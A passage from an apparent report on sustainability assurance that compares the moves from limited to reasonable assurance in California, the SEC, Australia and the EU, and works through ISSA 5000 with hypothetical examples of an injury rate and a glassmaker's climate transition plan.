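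| | What the assurance covers | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 253 (2023) | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | From 2026 | From 2030 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), climate rule (2024) | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if material | From financial year 2029 | From financial year 2033, largest companies only |
| Australia, Corporations Act and assurance standard | Climate report, in phases | From a company's first reporting year | From its fourth reporting year |

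SB 253 applies to US companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in California. The statute itself sets 2030 as the start date for reasonable assurance of Scope 1 and 2 emissions. For Scope 3 emissions, limited assurance starts in 2030, and there is no date for reasonable assurance.

The California Air Resources Board, which administers SB 253, has already relaxed the first step. It set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first reports and told companies that it would not require assurance on them. However, the board cannot remove the 2030 requirement without the legislature. Business groups have also challenged SB 253 in court. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a companion law on climate risk reports while the case continued, but it did not block SB 253.

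The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, adopted its rule in March 2024 and suspended it a month later because of lawsuits. In March 2025, after a change of administration, the commissioners voted to stop defending the rule. The court put the case on hold that September and left the SEC to decide whether to reconsider or defend the rule. No company has had to obtain assurance under it. The rule's deadlines were as definite as California's, but they were in an agency rule, and the agency's new majority opposed all of it.

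Australia's plan is the most ambitious of the three because it eventually requires reasonable assurance on the entire climate report, including the company's analysis of how it would fare under different future climates. The Corporations Act requires this for financial years starting on or after 1 July 2030. The Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, a government body, set out the steps leading up to it in a standard issued in January 2025.

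In its first year, a company needs limited assurance only on its scope 1 and 2 emissions, its governance and some of its disclosures about climate risks. It needs limited assurance on the whole report in the second and third years, and reasonable assurance from the fourth. The largest companies began with financial years starting in 2025, so they reach reasonable assurance in years starting in 2028. The smallest group was due to begin in July 2027 and would reach it in July 2030, when the Act requires it of every company covered.

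### Why some step-ups last longer

California's and Australia's step-ups are still law, but none of the four has taken effect yet. Four cases, two of which failed, are also too few to establish a rule, especially when the simplest explanation is political. The US government and the EU's institutions turned against existing reporting requirements, while California's legislature and Australia's government did not.

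The design of the laws still affected how easily opponents could stop the step-up to reasonable assurance. In California and Australia, the step-up takes effect unless the legislature intervenes. In the EU, it depended on further action by the Commission, which could have let the plan lapse without any new law. The Commission instead chose to have the step-up deleted, but companies had little reason to prepare for it in the meantime.

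Companies that prepare for a requirement gain a reason to support it. Suppose an Australian mining company spends A$2 million on better emissions records because it expects reasonable assurance in 2028. If the government then proposes to cancel the requirement, the company will have already paid much of the cost and may not want competitors to avoid it. The EU set no date for moving to reasonable assurance, so a comparable European company had good reason to wait.

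California's step-up is also much narrower than the EU's. It covers direct emissions and purchased energy, which companies can usually trace to fuel bills and electricity meters. European power stations have had reasonable assurance on their emissions since the carbon market began. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance on a full ESRS statement would also have to assess the company's judgments about which impacts on people and nature are severe enough to report. Opponents can fairly say that nobody knows how to assess those judgments reliably.

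The SEC's rule failed even though it was narrow, covering the same two scopes as California's. Australia will try a broader requirement from 2028, when practitioners will have to give reasonable assurance on statements about the future as well as on emissions. If many of them issue qualified conclusions or disclaimers, the government will probably come under pressure to narrow or delay the requirement.

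### Whether the EU's second step was ever feasible

A defender of Omnibus I could say that the EU lost nothing, because reasonable assurance on a full sustainability statement was never achievable. The EU's audit regulators, commenting on the draft of ISSA 5000, concentrated on limited assurance and said that the rules for reasonable assurance should be reassessed once companies and practitioners had gained experience (CEAOB, 2023). The Dutch results also support this view, since no company in that sample had reasonable assurance alone on its 2024 statement.

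Some obstacles had already gone, however. An international standard, ISSA 5000, has covered both limited and reasonable assurance since November 2024, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025) considers the ESRS suitable criteria for it. Several Dutch companies had bought reasonable assurance on at least part of their 2023 reports.

The defender is therefore probably right about the statement as a whole but wrong about many of its parts. A practitioner can give reasonable assurance on fuel use, accident numbers or the size of the workforce if the company keeps good records. But more testing may not bring the practitioner any closer to a positive conclusion on a judgment that one harm is more severe than another. The EU could have required reasonable assurance for information of the first kind and kept limited assurance for such judgments. Omnibus I rules out a compulsory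 reasonable assurance standard for either.

Infeasibility also does not explain why the EU had to delete the clause. Under the original law, the Commission could have assessed the question by 2028, found that reasonable assurance was not feasible and left companies at limited assurance. When it proposed the deletion in February 2025, companies were only beginning to publish their first reports, so the experience the CEAOB had wanted to wait for did not yet exist. The better argument for early deletion is that, under uncertainty, a cautious company might spend money preparing for a requirement that never comes.

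### Designing a later step

A law that starts with limited assurance and is meant to require reasonable assurance later should set a date for the change for any information that already has reliable records. The legislature could then drop the change only by voting to cancel a requirement that companies have been preparing for. A fixed date could do harm for information that rests on judgment. If the criteria are still unsuitable when the date arrives, practitioners will have to accept the engagements anyway and will probably issue a series of disclaimers.

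For that second group, the law could require a feasibility study with a deadline and specify what the study must measure. The regulator might pay for 50 companies to receive both levels of assurance on the same report, from different firms. Suppose limited assurance found material misstatements in 10 of the reports and reasonable assurance found them in 15. If reasonable assurance cost an extra half a million euros per company, the total would be €25 million, or €5 million for each additional misstated report found. Legislators could then debate whether that was worth paying. The EU had estimates of what reasonable assurance would cost but no comparable measure of what it would find.

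The same division could work for AI developers. Illinois and other governments that begin with modest audits could set a date for requiring reasonable assurance on test logs, incident records and whether a developer followed its own published procedures. They could require a lower level of assurance on the developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, or exclude that judgment from the assurance conclusion, until a trial showed that independent practitioners reach similar answers from the same evidence.

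## What a practitioner must do under ISSA 5000

ISSA 5000 covers a sustainability assurance engagement from the first talks with the client to the signed report. Until now, practitioners have combined rules from the general standard ISAE 3000, from ISAE 3410 for greenhouse gas statements and from national guidance. The IAASB wrote a separate standard to keep practice from diverging between countries and to address problems typical of sustainability reports, such as double materiality and data from suppliers. ISSA 5000 replaces both ISAE standards for sustainability work.

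ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so a company whose financial year is the calendar year will first come under it with its report on 2027. Practitioners may apply the standard earlier.

According to the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, 24 jurisdictions had adopted the standard or a local equivalent by September 2026, up from five in November 2025. They include Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom, but no EU member state. Several EU countries are waiting for the European Commission's standard on limited assurance. In the United States, the PCAOB writes its own standards, while the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is aligning its rules with ISSA 5000.

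Adopting the standard does not require any company to obtain assurance. China, Japan and Saudi Arabia have so far adopted it, or an equivalent, only for voluntary engagements.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants has published the full text of ISSA 5000, which has 212 numbered paragraphs followed by guidance numbered from A1. Rules with an L after the number apply only to limited assurance, and those with an R apply only to reasonable assurance.

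### Accepting the work

A hypothetical packaging company wants assurance on its injury rate. Its 20 factories recorded 240 injuries last year over 20 million hours of work, so it reports 12 injuries per million hours.

Before accepting the engagement, the practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Limited assurance requires the same access to evidence as reasonable assurance, because the practitioner may have to investigate further if something looks wrong (A206L). If the factories' records are too poor, the guidance suggests another kind of engagement for the first year, such as consulting (A205). But a practitioner who helps to build the injury records may not be independent enough to assure them later.

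The scope of the engagement matters too (A216). If the packaging company wanted assurance on its injury rate but not on its figure for deaths at work, the practitioner would need a good reason to accept.

Once the work has begun, a company may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because it cannot produce the evidence for reasonable assurance (paragraphs 87 and A223). If the practitioner discovers during the work that the criteria are unsuitable, they must consider withdrawing, and if they continue, they cannot give a clean conclusion (paragraph 83).

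### Criteria for an injury rate

The criteria must specify which injuries count and whose hours to include. Under ISSA 5000, criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results (A199). "Any injury that needed more than first aid" comes closer to meeting that definition than "any serious injury".

A company may write its own criteria, but readers must be able to see them (78). The practitioner also compares the company's reporting policies with the criteria used in its industry (109). If most packaging companies count injuries to agency workers and this one does not, its injury rate will look better than its competitors' even if its workplaces are no safer.

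### Materiality for each disclosure

Practitioners ordinarily consider materiality separately for different disclosures, because readers may tolerate a larger error in a tonnage of waste than in an injury rate (A299). For a number, they can set the threshold as a percentage of the reported figure. Where the criteria require double materiality, they ordinarily use the lower of the two resulting thresholds (A306).

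Suppose a 10% error in the packaging company's injury rate would not matter to investors, but a 5% error would matter to its workers. The practitioner uses 5%, which is 0.6 injuries per million hours, or 12 injuries if the hours worked are correct. This threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what readers need (A295).

The practitioner then sets a lower working figure, called performance materiality, because small errors at many factories can add up to a large one (100). In this example, it might be 8 injuries.

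A practitioner cannot take a percentage of text or pictures, so they consider how many people the matter affects, how severely, and whether the wording or presentation could mislead (A300). For example, a company might choose the scale of a graph to make a small fall in injuries look dramatic.

### Understanding the company and assessing the risks

Limited and reasonable assurance follow the same sequence. The practitioner first learns about the company, its legal obligations and its controls, then identifies where the disclosures could be materially wrong and plans tests for those areas. Most of these steps require more work for reasonable assurance.

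| Step | Limited assurance | What reasonable assurance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the controls work (113) | Ask staff | Use other procedures too, such as inspecting documents |
| Management's oversight of reporting (114) | Understand it | Evaluate whether management maintains a culture of honesty |
| The company's own risk assessment and monitoring (115–116) | Learn the results | Learn how the processes work and judge whether they suit the company |
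| Individual controls (119R–120) | Examine only those the practitioner plans to test | Examine others needed to assess the risks, and test controls where other evidence would not be enough |
| Risks of material misstatement (122) | Assess them for the disclosure as a whole | Assess each way in which the disclosure could be wrong |
| Managers overriding controls (123R, 150R) | No separate rule | Always treat this as a high risk and test management's adjustments |
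| Results that differ from expectations (144) | Ask management, then consider whether to do more | Obtain evidence for management's explanation |
| Adjustments made while compiling the report (149) | Ask management about material ones | Obtain evidence about them |

Estimates and forward-looking information have their own pair of rules (146), which matter most for transition plans.

The difference in the row on assessing risks is large in practice. For limited assurance, the practitioner can ask whether the injury rate as a whole is likely to be wrong. For reasonable assurance, they have to consider three questions separately, each of which needs a different test: whether the factories' logs contain every injury, whether staff classified each one correctly, and whether the hours are right.

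### The injury rate under limited assurance

The practitioner interviews the head of safety and checks that the total includes all 20 factories and matches their injury logs. They then compare 40 entries from the logs of two factories with the medical files and find that staff classified all 40 correctly.

Next, the practitioner compares each factory's figure with the previous year's. One factory reported 2 injuries, down from 12, and its manager credits new guards on the machines. The practitioner must ask about the change and consider whether the answer is adequate, but does not always have to obtain evidence for it (144L). The explanation is plausible, so the practitioner signs a clean conclusion and the company publishes an injury rate of 12.

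The logs omit 28 injuries, 10 of them at that factory. The true total is 268, which makes the rate 13.4. The error is more than twice the materiality threshold.

The practitioner took the 40 records from the logs, so they could not have revealed injuries that were missing from the logs. Checking 400 entries from the same logs would not have revealed those injuries either.

A more sceptical practitioner might have asked when the factory installed the guards. Guards installed in November, for example, could hardly explain a low figure for the whole year. The practitioner would then have to keep gathering evidence until they could say whether the rate was materially wrong (148L). They might check the factory clinic's 150 treatment records and find the 10 missing injuries. Ten is below the threshold of 12, but other factories may have made the same mistake, so the practitioner would have to consider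 extending the work (155). Limited assurance can catch the error, but only if the practitioner questions the explanation.

### The injury rate under reasonable assurance

A practitioner giving reasonable assurance treats injuries missing from the logs as a separate risk and looks for records kept independently of the logs. The factories' clinics hold 3,000 treatment records for the year, mostly for minor first aid. The practitioner draws 300 at random, checks whether the logs include every injury that needed more than first aid, and finds that three are missing.

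Scaling up gives an estimate of 30 missing injuries (3 ÷ 300 × 3,000). The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from 7 to 84 (the 95% confidence interval). ISSA 5000 requires a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a misleading result to "an appropriately low level" (145), but it doesn't set a specific size.

The practitioner reports the errors and asks management to correct them (156). Management goes through all 3,000 records, finds 28 missing injuries and raises the published rate to 13.4. The practitioner must then test management's review (157), perhaps by rechecking another 100 records, before stating positively that the rate complies with the criteria.

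Both companies receive a clean conclusion, one on a rate of 12 and the other on 13.4. A reader could not tell from the conclusions alone that the second practitioner found an error the first missed.

An AI developer's log of safety incidents may be incomplete, just as the injury logs may be. A practitioner can sample entries to check whether the developer described them correctly, but has to search other records, such as user complaints or monitoring alerts, to find incidents that nobody entered.

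### Evaluating the evidence

At the end of the work, the practitioner adds up the errors that management has not corrected and decides whether they are material, alone or together (160). The practitioner must weigh evidence against the disclosure as well as evidence for it (178). They also consider whether management's choices together show bias, even if each is reasonable by itself (179).

If management had refused to add the 28 injuries, the practitioner could not have given a clean conclusion. If the engagement covered a full sustainability report, the practitioner would probably have given a qualified conclusion with an exception for the injury rate. If it covered only the injury rate, the error would have affected everything the practitioner was attesting, and an adverse conclusion would have been more appropriate.

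Management must also confirm in writing that it has given the practitioner all the relevant information and access (165). If it won't, or if the practitioner seriously doubts the honesty of the people signing, the practitioner must disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement (170).

Correcting only one year's figure can make the trend misleading. If the factories' logs had the same gaps the year before, a rise from 12 to 13.4 may only reflect better counting. A practitioner who suspects that last year's figure is materially wrong must raise this with management, even if the conclusion covers only the current year (211).

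### The assurance report

The assurance report begins with the practitioner's conclusion, followed by its basis (190). A limited assurance report must state that the practitioner obtained substantially less assurance than in a reasonable assurance engagement. For a listed company, the report names the person in charge of the engagement, unless this would create a serious threat to that person's safety (191).

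One report can combine both levels. The packaging company could obtain reasonable assurance on its injury rate and limited assurance on everything else, provided there is enough justification for the difference (A208).

Every limited assurance report must include a summary of the work performed, which is hard to standardise. IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) supplies model wording for many passages but only outlines this summary, partly because IAASB staff did not want to encourage boilerplate. This was sensible, given that many Dutch practitioners used nearly identical emphasis paragraphs in their reports for 2024.

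### Experts and other practitioners

Few assurance firms employ someone who can judge whether a back injury needed more than first aid. The practitioner may hire a doctor to make that judgment, after checking the doctor's competence and objectivity, agreeing on the task and learning enough about the field to evaluate the answer (56–57). A doctor who helped the company design its injury log would be a poor choice, and ethics rules may forbid it.

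The practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion. If the assurance report mentions an expert's work, it must not imply that this work reduces the practitioner's responsibility, and it may name the expert only if the law requires it (192). The engagement leader must know the subject well enough to ask experts the right questions (A82). By the same rule, an accounting firm that hired specialists to test an AI model would need an engagement leader who could challenge their results.

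If the company used its own expert, such as a consultant it paid to classify the injuries, the practitioner examines the expert's qualifications, methods and independence from management before relying on the work (92).

ISSA 5000 distinguishes two ways of using another assurance firm. If the lead practitioner can direct and review the other firm's work, its staff become part of the engagement team (43). This would be normal if a local firm visited the packaging company's factories in Brazil. If the lead practitioner cannot be sufficiently involved, perhaps because the other firm has already finished, they cannot rely on its signature alone and have to assess its competence, the scope of its work and whether the evidence is adequate (50).

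### Evidence from suppliers

Of the packaging company's 20 million hours, 2 million come from a staffing agency that supplies temporary workers. If the agency actually supplied only 1 million, the 240 reported injuries would give a rate of 12.6 per million hours instead of 12. That error is just large enough to be material, even if the injury logs contain no errors.

The practitioner could ask the agency to confirm the figure. This is useful if the company has its own records, such as entries at the factory gates, to compare with the agency's confirmation. If the company has none, the confirmation only repeats what is in the agency's records and is not enough evidence by itself (A290).

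An agency with hundreds of customers can hire one practitioner to produce an assurance report for all of them, so that it doesn't have to show its payroll to each customer's practitioner. ISSA 5000 calls this a one-to-many report. The packaging company's practitioner may use it after checking that the tests and their results are detailed enough and that the agency's practitioner worked to an adequate standard (51).

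Reporting rules often let companies use industry averages when suppliers will not provide data. The practitioner can then be limited to checking that the company made a reasonable effort to get the data and that its estimate is reasonable (A290). But the practitioner still needs sufficient evidence, however little the supplier discloses (A252). Without it, they must qualify or disclaim the conclusion, or withdraw.

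### Fraud and greenwashing

The factory manager who credited the machine guards might have left the 10 injuries out on purpose. ISSA 5000 requires the practitioner to find out which measures the company uses to set managers' pay (110). If the manager's bonus depended on a low injury rate, the practitioner would have a reason to look more closely.

A practitioner who suspects fraud has to find out what happened, discuss it with a suitable level of management unless the law forbids it, and reconsider how far to trust the company's other evidence (129–131). They also check whether the law or their ethics code requires them to tell an outside authority (67).

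These duties mostly begin once the practitioner has a suspicion. The practitioner may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them (A89). In China's carbon market, consultants and laboratories produced false coal test reports, and a practitioner could have accepted a convincing one and still complied with this rule. Under reasonable assurance, the practitioner must at least assume that managers might override controls, and must ask staff about unusual adjustments and test those adjustments. Limited assurance requires the practitioner to ask about known or suspected fraud (112) but not to take those further steps.

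Greenwashing, which means making a company look greener than it is, ranges from fraud to careless marketing. Biased judgments count as fraud if management intends to mislead (A32). Several other rules can catch exaggeration without proof of intent:

- The practitioner reads the rest of the document that contains the assured information. If the chief executive's letter boasts of the company's safest year while the injury rate has risen, the practitioner asks for a correction. If the company refuses, they must act, for example by describing the problem in the assurance report or withdrawing (172–176).
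- Where the reporting rules call for fair presentation, the practitioner considers the structure and presentation of the whole report (182).
- Under rules that require only compliance, the practitioner does not have to make that wider assessment. But if they conclude that the report is misleading anyway, they must raise it with management and decide whether to tell readers (184).

The practitioner only has to read documents that contain the assured information, so the first of these rules would not cover an advertisement published separately from the sustainability report.

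### Ethics and quality rules for every profession

The IAASB says any competent practitioner, accountant or not, can use ISSA 5000, provided they follow an ethics code and belong to a firm with a system for managing the quality of its work.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) wrote the ethics code. The code's part on sustainability assurance, IESSA, covers all practitioners who do this work, including non-accountants, according to IAASB and IESBA's *ISSA 5000 and IESSA* (2025). A practitioner must look for threats to their objectivity and remove them, reduce them to an acceptable level or decline the work. Threats include having a financial interest in the client, reviewing one's own earlier work, and growing too familiar with the client's managers (A59).

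The quality standard, ISQM 1, applies to the firm and covers how it accepts clients, assigns staff, supervises their work and corrects weaknesses that its own monitoring finds (A70–A71). Each engagement needs a file that shows an experienced practitioner with no connection to the engagement what the team did and why (69). The firm ordinarily keeps the file for at least five years (A182), so an inspector can examine the work long after the practitioner has signed.

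An engineering or certification firm may use rules other than the accountants' code and quality standard only if a suitable authority, such as a regulator or an officially recognised accreditation body, has determined that they are at least as demanding. The assurance report must name both the rules and the authority (190). Without such a determination, the firm must adopt the accountants' code and quality standard to claim compliance with ISSA 5000.

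The person leading an engagement needs extensive training in assurance and adequate knowledge of the subject (33). An engineer who understands factory accidents but has never planned an assurance engagement would not qualify, nor would an accountant who knows nothing about workplace safety. Both requirements would be hard to meet for AI, because experienced evaluators and assurance practitioners mostly come from different professions.

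ISSA 5000 lets clients choose and pay their practitioners. But it also allows someone other than the client's management to hire the practitioner (18). A government could therefore combine the standard with a central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment.

### Criticisms and the IAASB's replies

The injury example illustrates the main objection to limited assurance. Two practitioners could both comply with ISSA 5000 even if one accepted the manager's explanation and the other went through the clinic's records. The standard leaves the amount of work to professional judgment, within the wide range that limited assurance allows.

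The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), which its staff wrote for an EU audience, defends the reliance on judgment by saying that principles-based rules let practitioners adapt their work to companies of very different size and complexity. This is a good reason to let methods vary, since a sensible test for a company with one factory would be inadequate for one with 200. But it does not explain why readers should have to accept such a wide range of confidence under a single label.

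ISSA 5000 requires a risk assessment for every limited assurance engagement, even in the first year, which makes it stricter than the temporary guidelines of the EU's audit regulators. EU regulators and companies could reasonably see this requirement as either better assurance or extra cost.

Smaller accounting firms have reason to worry about the length of the rules, which contain 46 pages of requirements. IAASB staff made a separate extract for each level of assurance, with 38 pages of requirements for limited assurance and 39 for reasonable assurance, so a firm that offers only limited assurance has almost as much to learn. The IAASB replies that a sole practitioner can plan a simple engagement without an elaborate process, and that the work can be more straightforward at a company with simple records.

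Another dispute concerned criteria set by law. European stakeholders did not want each practitioner to reassess whether the ESRS were suitable, so the IAASB let practitioners presume that criteria set by law are suitable. This avoids repeated argument over the same text and makes conclusions more comparable, but it also makes it easier for a practitioner to accept a legal requirement that is too vague to check consistently.

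Firms outside accountancy face a different burden, because the default ethics and quality rules come from the accounting profession. The IAASB lets these firms use equivalent rules instead, and in *ISSA 5000* it promises "a level playing field for all assurance practitioners". But a certification firm cannot use this option until a national authority has recognised its rules, so a level playing field will depend on those authorities. The IAASB is also setting up a group of about 12 practitioners from accounting and other firms to report problems in applying the standard.

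Anyone may submit a problem to the IAASB, but the board keeps submissions confidential and does not answer them individually. It may discuss the issues publicly, but outsiders cannot see for themselves which rules practitioners find hardest to apply. The board has also committed to writing no further standards in this series until countries have had time to adopt ISSA 5000 and practice has settled, so a regulator that wants a higher minimum for limited assurance in the next few years will probably have to set one itself.

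## Assuring a climate transition plan

A climate transition plan describes how a company will cut its greenhouse gas emissions and pay for the change. It combines records of the past with intentions for the next decade or more, and the assurance practitioner usually has to cover both in one conclusion.

Accountancy Europe's *CSRD readiness* (2024) lists what the ESRS required companies to disclose about a climate transition plan in their first reports, if climate was a material topic. Companies had to explain how their targets fit with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, which actions would cut emissions, how much money supported those actions, how existing assets might lock in future emissions, and what progress they had made. A company with no plan had to state whether and when it would adopt one, and the practitioner would check that statement instead.

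Suppose a glassmaker announces in its report on 2026 that it will cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions from 1,000,000 tonnes in 2020 to 500,000 by 2030. It describes four measures for doing so.

| Measure | Planned cut (tonnes) | Position when the report comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable electricity | 200,000 | Supply contracts signed until 2035 |
| Recovering waste heat | 100,000 | Board has approved the full €60 million |
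| More recycled glass | 80,000 | Trials under way at two of eight factories |
| Hydrogen furnaces | 120,000 | No manufacturer sells them yet |

The first three measures add up to a cut of 38%. The other 12 percentage points depend on the furnaces.

### What a practitioner can conclude about the future

No practitioner can attest to whether the glassmaker will reach 500,000 tonnes, which is what a reader would most like to know. ISSA 5000, in the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, states that a practitioner cannot determine whether a forecast result will occur (A242). It doesn't require evidence on whether the company will achieve a target or a strategy (A452).

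Auditors had already met this problem with profit forecasts, which companies publish when they sell shares or borrow money. The standard for that work is ISAE 3400, reprinted in IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 2*. It covers financial information, so it would not govern the glassmaker's emissions plan, but it separates the possible conclusions more clearly than ISSA 5000 does. The auditor gives two:

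- On the assumptions, the auditor normally gives a cautious conclusion: nothing came to their attention to suggest that the assumptions fail to provide a reasonable basis for the forecast.
- On the preparation, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the company worked out the forecast properly from those assumptions and presented it according to the reporting rules.

The auditor then warns that actual results are likely to differ from the forecast, perhaps materially.

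The second conclusion can be firmer because it concerns work the company has already done. Suppose the glassmaker generates electricity from waste heat and counts 30,000 tonnes of savings for replacing electricity that its renewable contracts already cover. It has counted those tonnes twice, so the four measures add up to a 47% cut instead of 50%. A practitioner can be certain of this error without knowing what will happen by 2030.

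ISAE 3400 also distinguishes a forecast from a projection. A forecast rests on events that management expects to happen and actions it expects to take. A projection rests at least partly on hypothetical assumptions, which management does not necessarily expect to come true. If the glassmaker's managers expect to buy hydrogen furnaces in time, their plan is a forecast, and the auditor needs evidence to support that expectation. If they only hope to, the plan is a projection. The auditor then does not need evidence that the furnaces will go on sale, but has to state in the conclusion that it assumes they will.

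ISSA 5000's guidance keeps the distinction between forecasts and projections. For a forecast, the practitioner may look for evidence that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the information, while for a projection they may check that the hypothetical assumptions suit its purpose.

### The baseline and the target

The baseline is the easiest part to check because the emissions of 2020, like those of any past year, left fuel and electricity records. A practitioner can give reasonable assurance on it, but may do much less under limited assurance. ACCA and CA ANZ's *Demystifying the assurance of estimates and forward-looking information* (2026), a case study by two accountancy bodies, describes a fictional consumer goods company that promises to eliminate its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, from 2.10 million tonnes in 2016. For limited assurance, the practitioner learns how the company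 collected the data and checks that it describes the baseline clearly. The practitioner traces selected figures back to their source only for reasonable assurance.

An accurate baseline can still make the plan look more ambitious than it is. If the glassmaker's emissions were unusually high in 2020 and were normally about 900,000 tonnes, reaching 500,000 would be a cut of 44% from the normal level. The practitioner should ask why the company chose 2020 as the baseline year.

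Buying and selling factories causes a similar problem. If the glassmaker sells a factory that emitted 150,000 tonnes, its own emissions fall by that amount even if the new owner changes nothing. A fair comparison would also remove the factory from the baseline, leaving 850,000 tonnes and a 2030 target of 425,000. An acquisition adds emissions, and the chief sustainability officer of Euroclear, a financial services company, told Accountancy Europe that a single large one can destroy a transition plan.

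ISSA 5000 suggests using board minutes and internal reports to check whether the target itself exists and has a reasonable basis, and whether management intends to pursue it and is able to (A453R). The practitioner can therefore conclude that the board adopted a target of 500,000 tonnes. This is worth checking because a marketing department could announce a target that the board never discussed.

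### The assumptions

The four measures rest on the assumption that the glassmaker will produce as much glass in 2030 as it did in 2020. If output grew by 10%, and emissions would otherwise have grown with it, the same 500,000 tonnes of savings would leave emissions at 600,000 tonnes, a cut of only 40%. This assumption is clearly significant under ISSA 5000, which calls an assumption significant if a reasonable variation in it would materially change the result.

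Nobody knows how much glass the company will sell in 2030, but the practitioner can find out what its managers expect. Suppose the finance department justified a new production line by forecasting that sales would rise by 10%. The company cannot reasonably use that forecast to raise money while assuming flat sales to promise lower emissions. ISSA 5000 tells practitioners to compare assumptions across the business in this way (A457R), and the comparison works for almost any long-term plan.

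The required work depends on the level of assurance (paragraph 146). For limited assurance, the practitioner evaluates whether management applied the criteria properly, whether its methods are appropriate and consistent, and whether any changes from last year are justified. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must also do at least one of three things:

- test the method, assumptions and data that management used;
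- make an independent estimate, either a single figure or a range;
- use evidence from events up to the date of the assurance report.

The practitioner might investigate how much recycled glass the company can buy and conclude that using it would save between 50,000 and 90,000 tonnes. Management's figure of 80,000 is within that range. But if its figures for several measures are all near the top of the practitioner's ranges, the plan as a whole is optimistic, and the practitioner has to consider whether management is biased.

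A range helps only if it is narrow enough to rule out some figures. For the furnaces, it might run from zero to 120,000 tonnes, which would include any figure management chose. Evidence about the future often leaves a range this wide, and ISSA 5000 says that such evidence may itself be speculative (A243).

Under ISAE 3400, the auditor also looks at how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were and why they went wrong. The auditor then considers how far ahead the current forecast reaches, because it should not extend beyond the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. A glassmaker that signs ten-year electricity contracts may have such a basis for 2030, but few companies could show one for every step to 2050.

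### Actions and money

The practitioner can verify present commitments with much more certainty than future savings. Signed electricity contracts and board approvals already exist, so the practitioner can read them and see whether the glassmaker may cancel them without penalty. Board records will show whether the board approved €60 million for the waste heat equipment, but the 100,000 tonnes that the equipment is expected to save is an engineering estimate.

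If a climate transition programme needs €300 million and the board has approved only €60 million of that, it is misleading for the plan to say "we are investing €300 million". In the ACCA and CA ANZ case, the practitioner finds that parts of the plan depend on investment the board has yet to approve and on technology still in development, and asks management to make this clear. Under limited assurance, the practitioner checks that the plan distinguishes between actions the company has taken and those it only intends to take. Under reasonable assurance, they also inspect approvals or contracts.

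### Scenario analysis and the 1.5°C claim

Companies use scenario analysis to work out how they would fare in different futures, such as one with a high carbon price. The practitioner checks that the company has worked out what each scenario would entail, but doesn't have to decide which future is likely, because the scenarios aren't meant as predictions. In an example from ISAE 3400, a company that assumes its sales will outgrow its factory must also include the cost of a bigger factory or of subcontracting.

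Suppose the glassmaker examines a scenario in which it pays €200 for every tonne it emits in 2030. It assumes emissions of 500,000 tonnes and calculates a bill of €100 million. If the furnaces are not available, it would emit 620,000 tonnes and owe €124 million. The €100 million figure is correct only if the plan succeeds, which is an odd assumption for a test of the company's resilience. A practitioner could require the company to disclose the assumption and question why it left out the worse case.

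The claim that a plan fits the 1.5°C limit on warming is harder to check. Global temperature depends on everyone's emissions, so the company compares its target with a pathway, a published schedule of emission cuts that researchers consider compatible with that limit. Researchers disagree about how much each industry should cut. If one pathway requires a 42% cut between 2020 and 2030 and another requires 55%, the glassmaker's 50% target meets the first but not the second.

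A practitioner can confirm that the target meets a named pathway and that the company disclosed which one it used. They can also check that the pathway suits the company's industry and emissions. But they have no evidence for the broader claim that the glassmaker is doing its fair share. That claim also depends on the furnaces, because without them the expected cut is 38%, which is too small to meet even the easier pathway.

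### A measure that depends on an unsold technology

The manufacturer of the hydrogen furnaces expects to start selling them in January 2028, and installation would take two years, so they would begin working in January 2030, just in time. A six-month delay would halve their contribution that year, leaving emissions at 560,000 tonnes, a cut of 44%. A one-year delay would reduce the cut to 38%.

The practitioner's conclusion depends on what the company tells readers about this and on what the evidence shows.

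| Situation | ISAE 3400, if it applied | ISSA 5000 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan labels the furnaces as a hypothetical assumption and gives the 38% figure without them | Clean conclusion on a projection, stating that it assumes sales begin in 2028 | Clean conclusion, with a section on inherent limitations |
| The plan promises that four measures "will" halve emissions and doesn't mention that the furnaces are not on sale | Qualified or adverse opinion, or withdrawal | Practitioner asks for a correction; if management refuses, qualified or adverse conclusion |
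| The manufacturer has told the company that sales cannot begin before 2032 | Practitioner declines the work, withdraws or gives an adverse opinion | Target may still exist, but the explanation of how the company will reach it is wrong; same result as above unless management rewrites it |
| The company refuses to show its correspondence with the manufacturer, and no other evidence is available | Disclaimer or withdrawal | Qualified conclusion, disclaimer or withdrawal |

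In the second situation, the omission is material because the furnaces account for 24% of the promised reduction. As with the packaging company's injury rate, the choice between a qualified and an adverse conclusion depends on how much else the engagement covers.

The practitioner also has to watch for new developments until the assurance report is signed. If the manufacturer announces a two-year delay three weeks before that date, the practitioner must consider whether the plan properly reflects the delay.

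Under ISAE 3400, a company should disclose which assumptions are hypothetical and, where an important one is highly uncertain, how much the result depends on it. The glassmaker could do this in two sentences, and an investor would learn far more from them than from a statement that the future is uncertain. It could first say that it has signed contracts or approved money for measures worth 30 percentage points of the cut and is testing another measure worth 8. It could then say that the remaining 12 points depend on furnaces that must go on sale by January 2028, and that a one-year delay would remove all 12 from the 2030 figure.

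Even with good disclosure, assumptions that each look reasonable can add up to an unlikely plan. Suppose the four measures have independent chances of 95%, 90%, 80% and 50% of delivering their full savings, and otherwise deliver nothing. The chance that all four succeed is then only 34% (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50), and the expected cut is about 40%. Neither standard requires the company to publish this calculation, but a practitioner giving reasonable assurance could use it to check a plan that presents 50% as the expected result.

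### The warning in the assurance report

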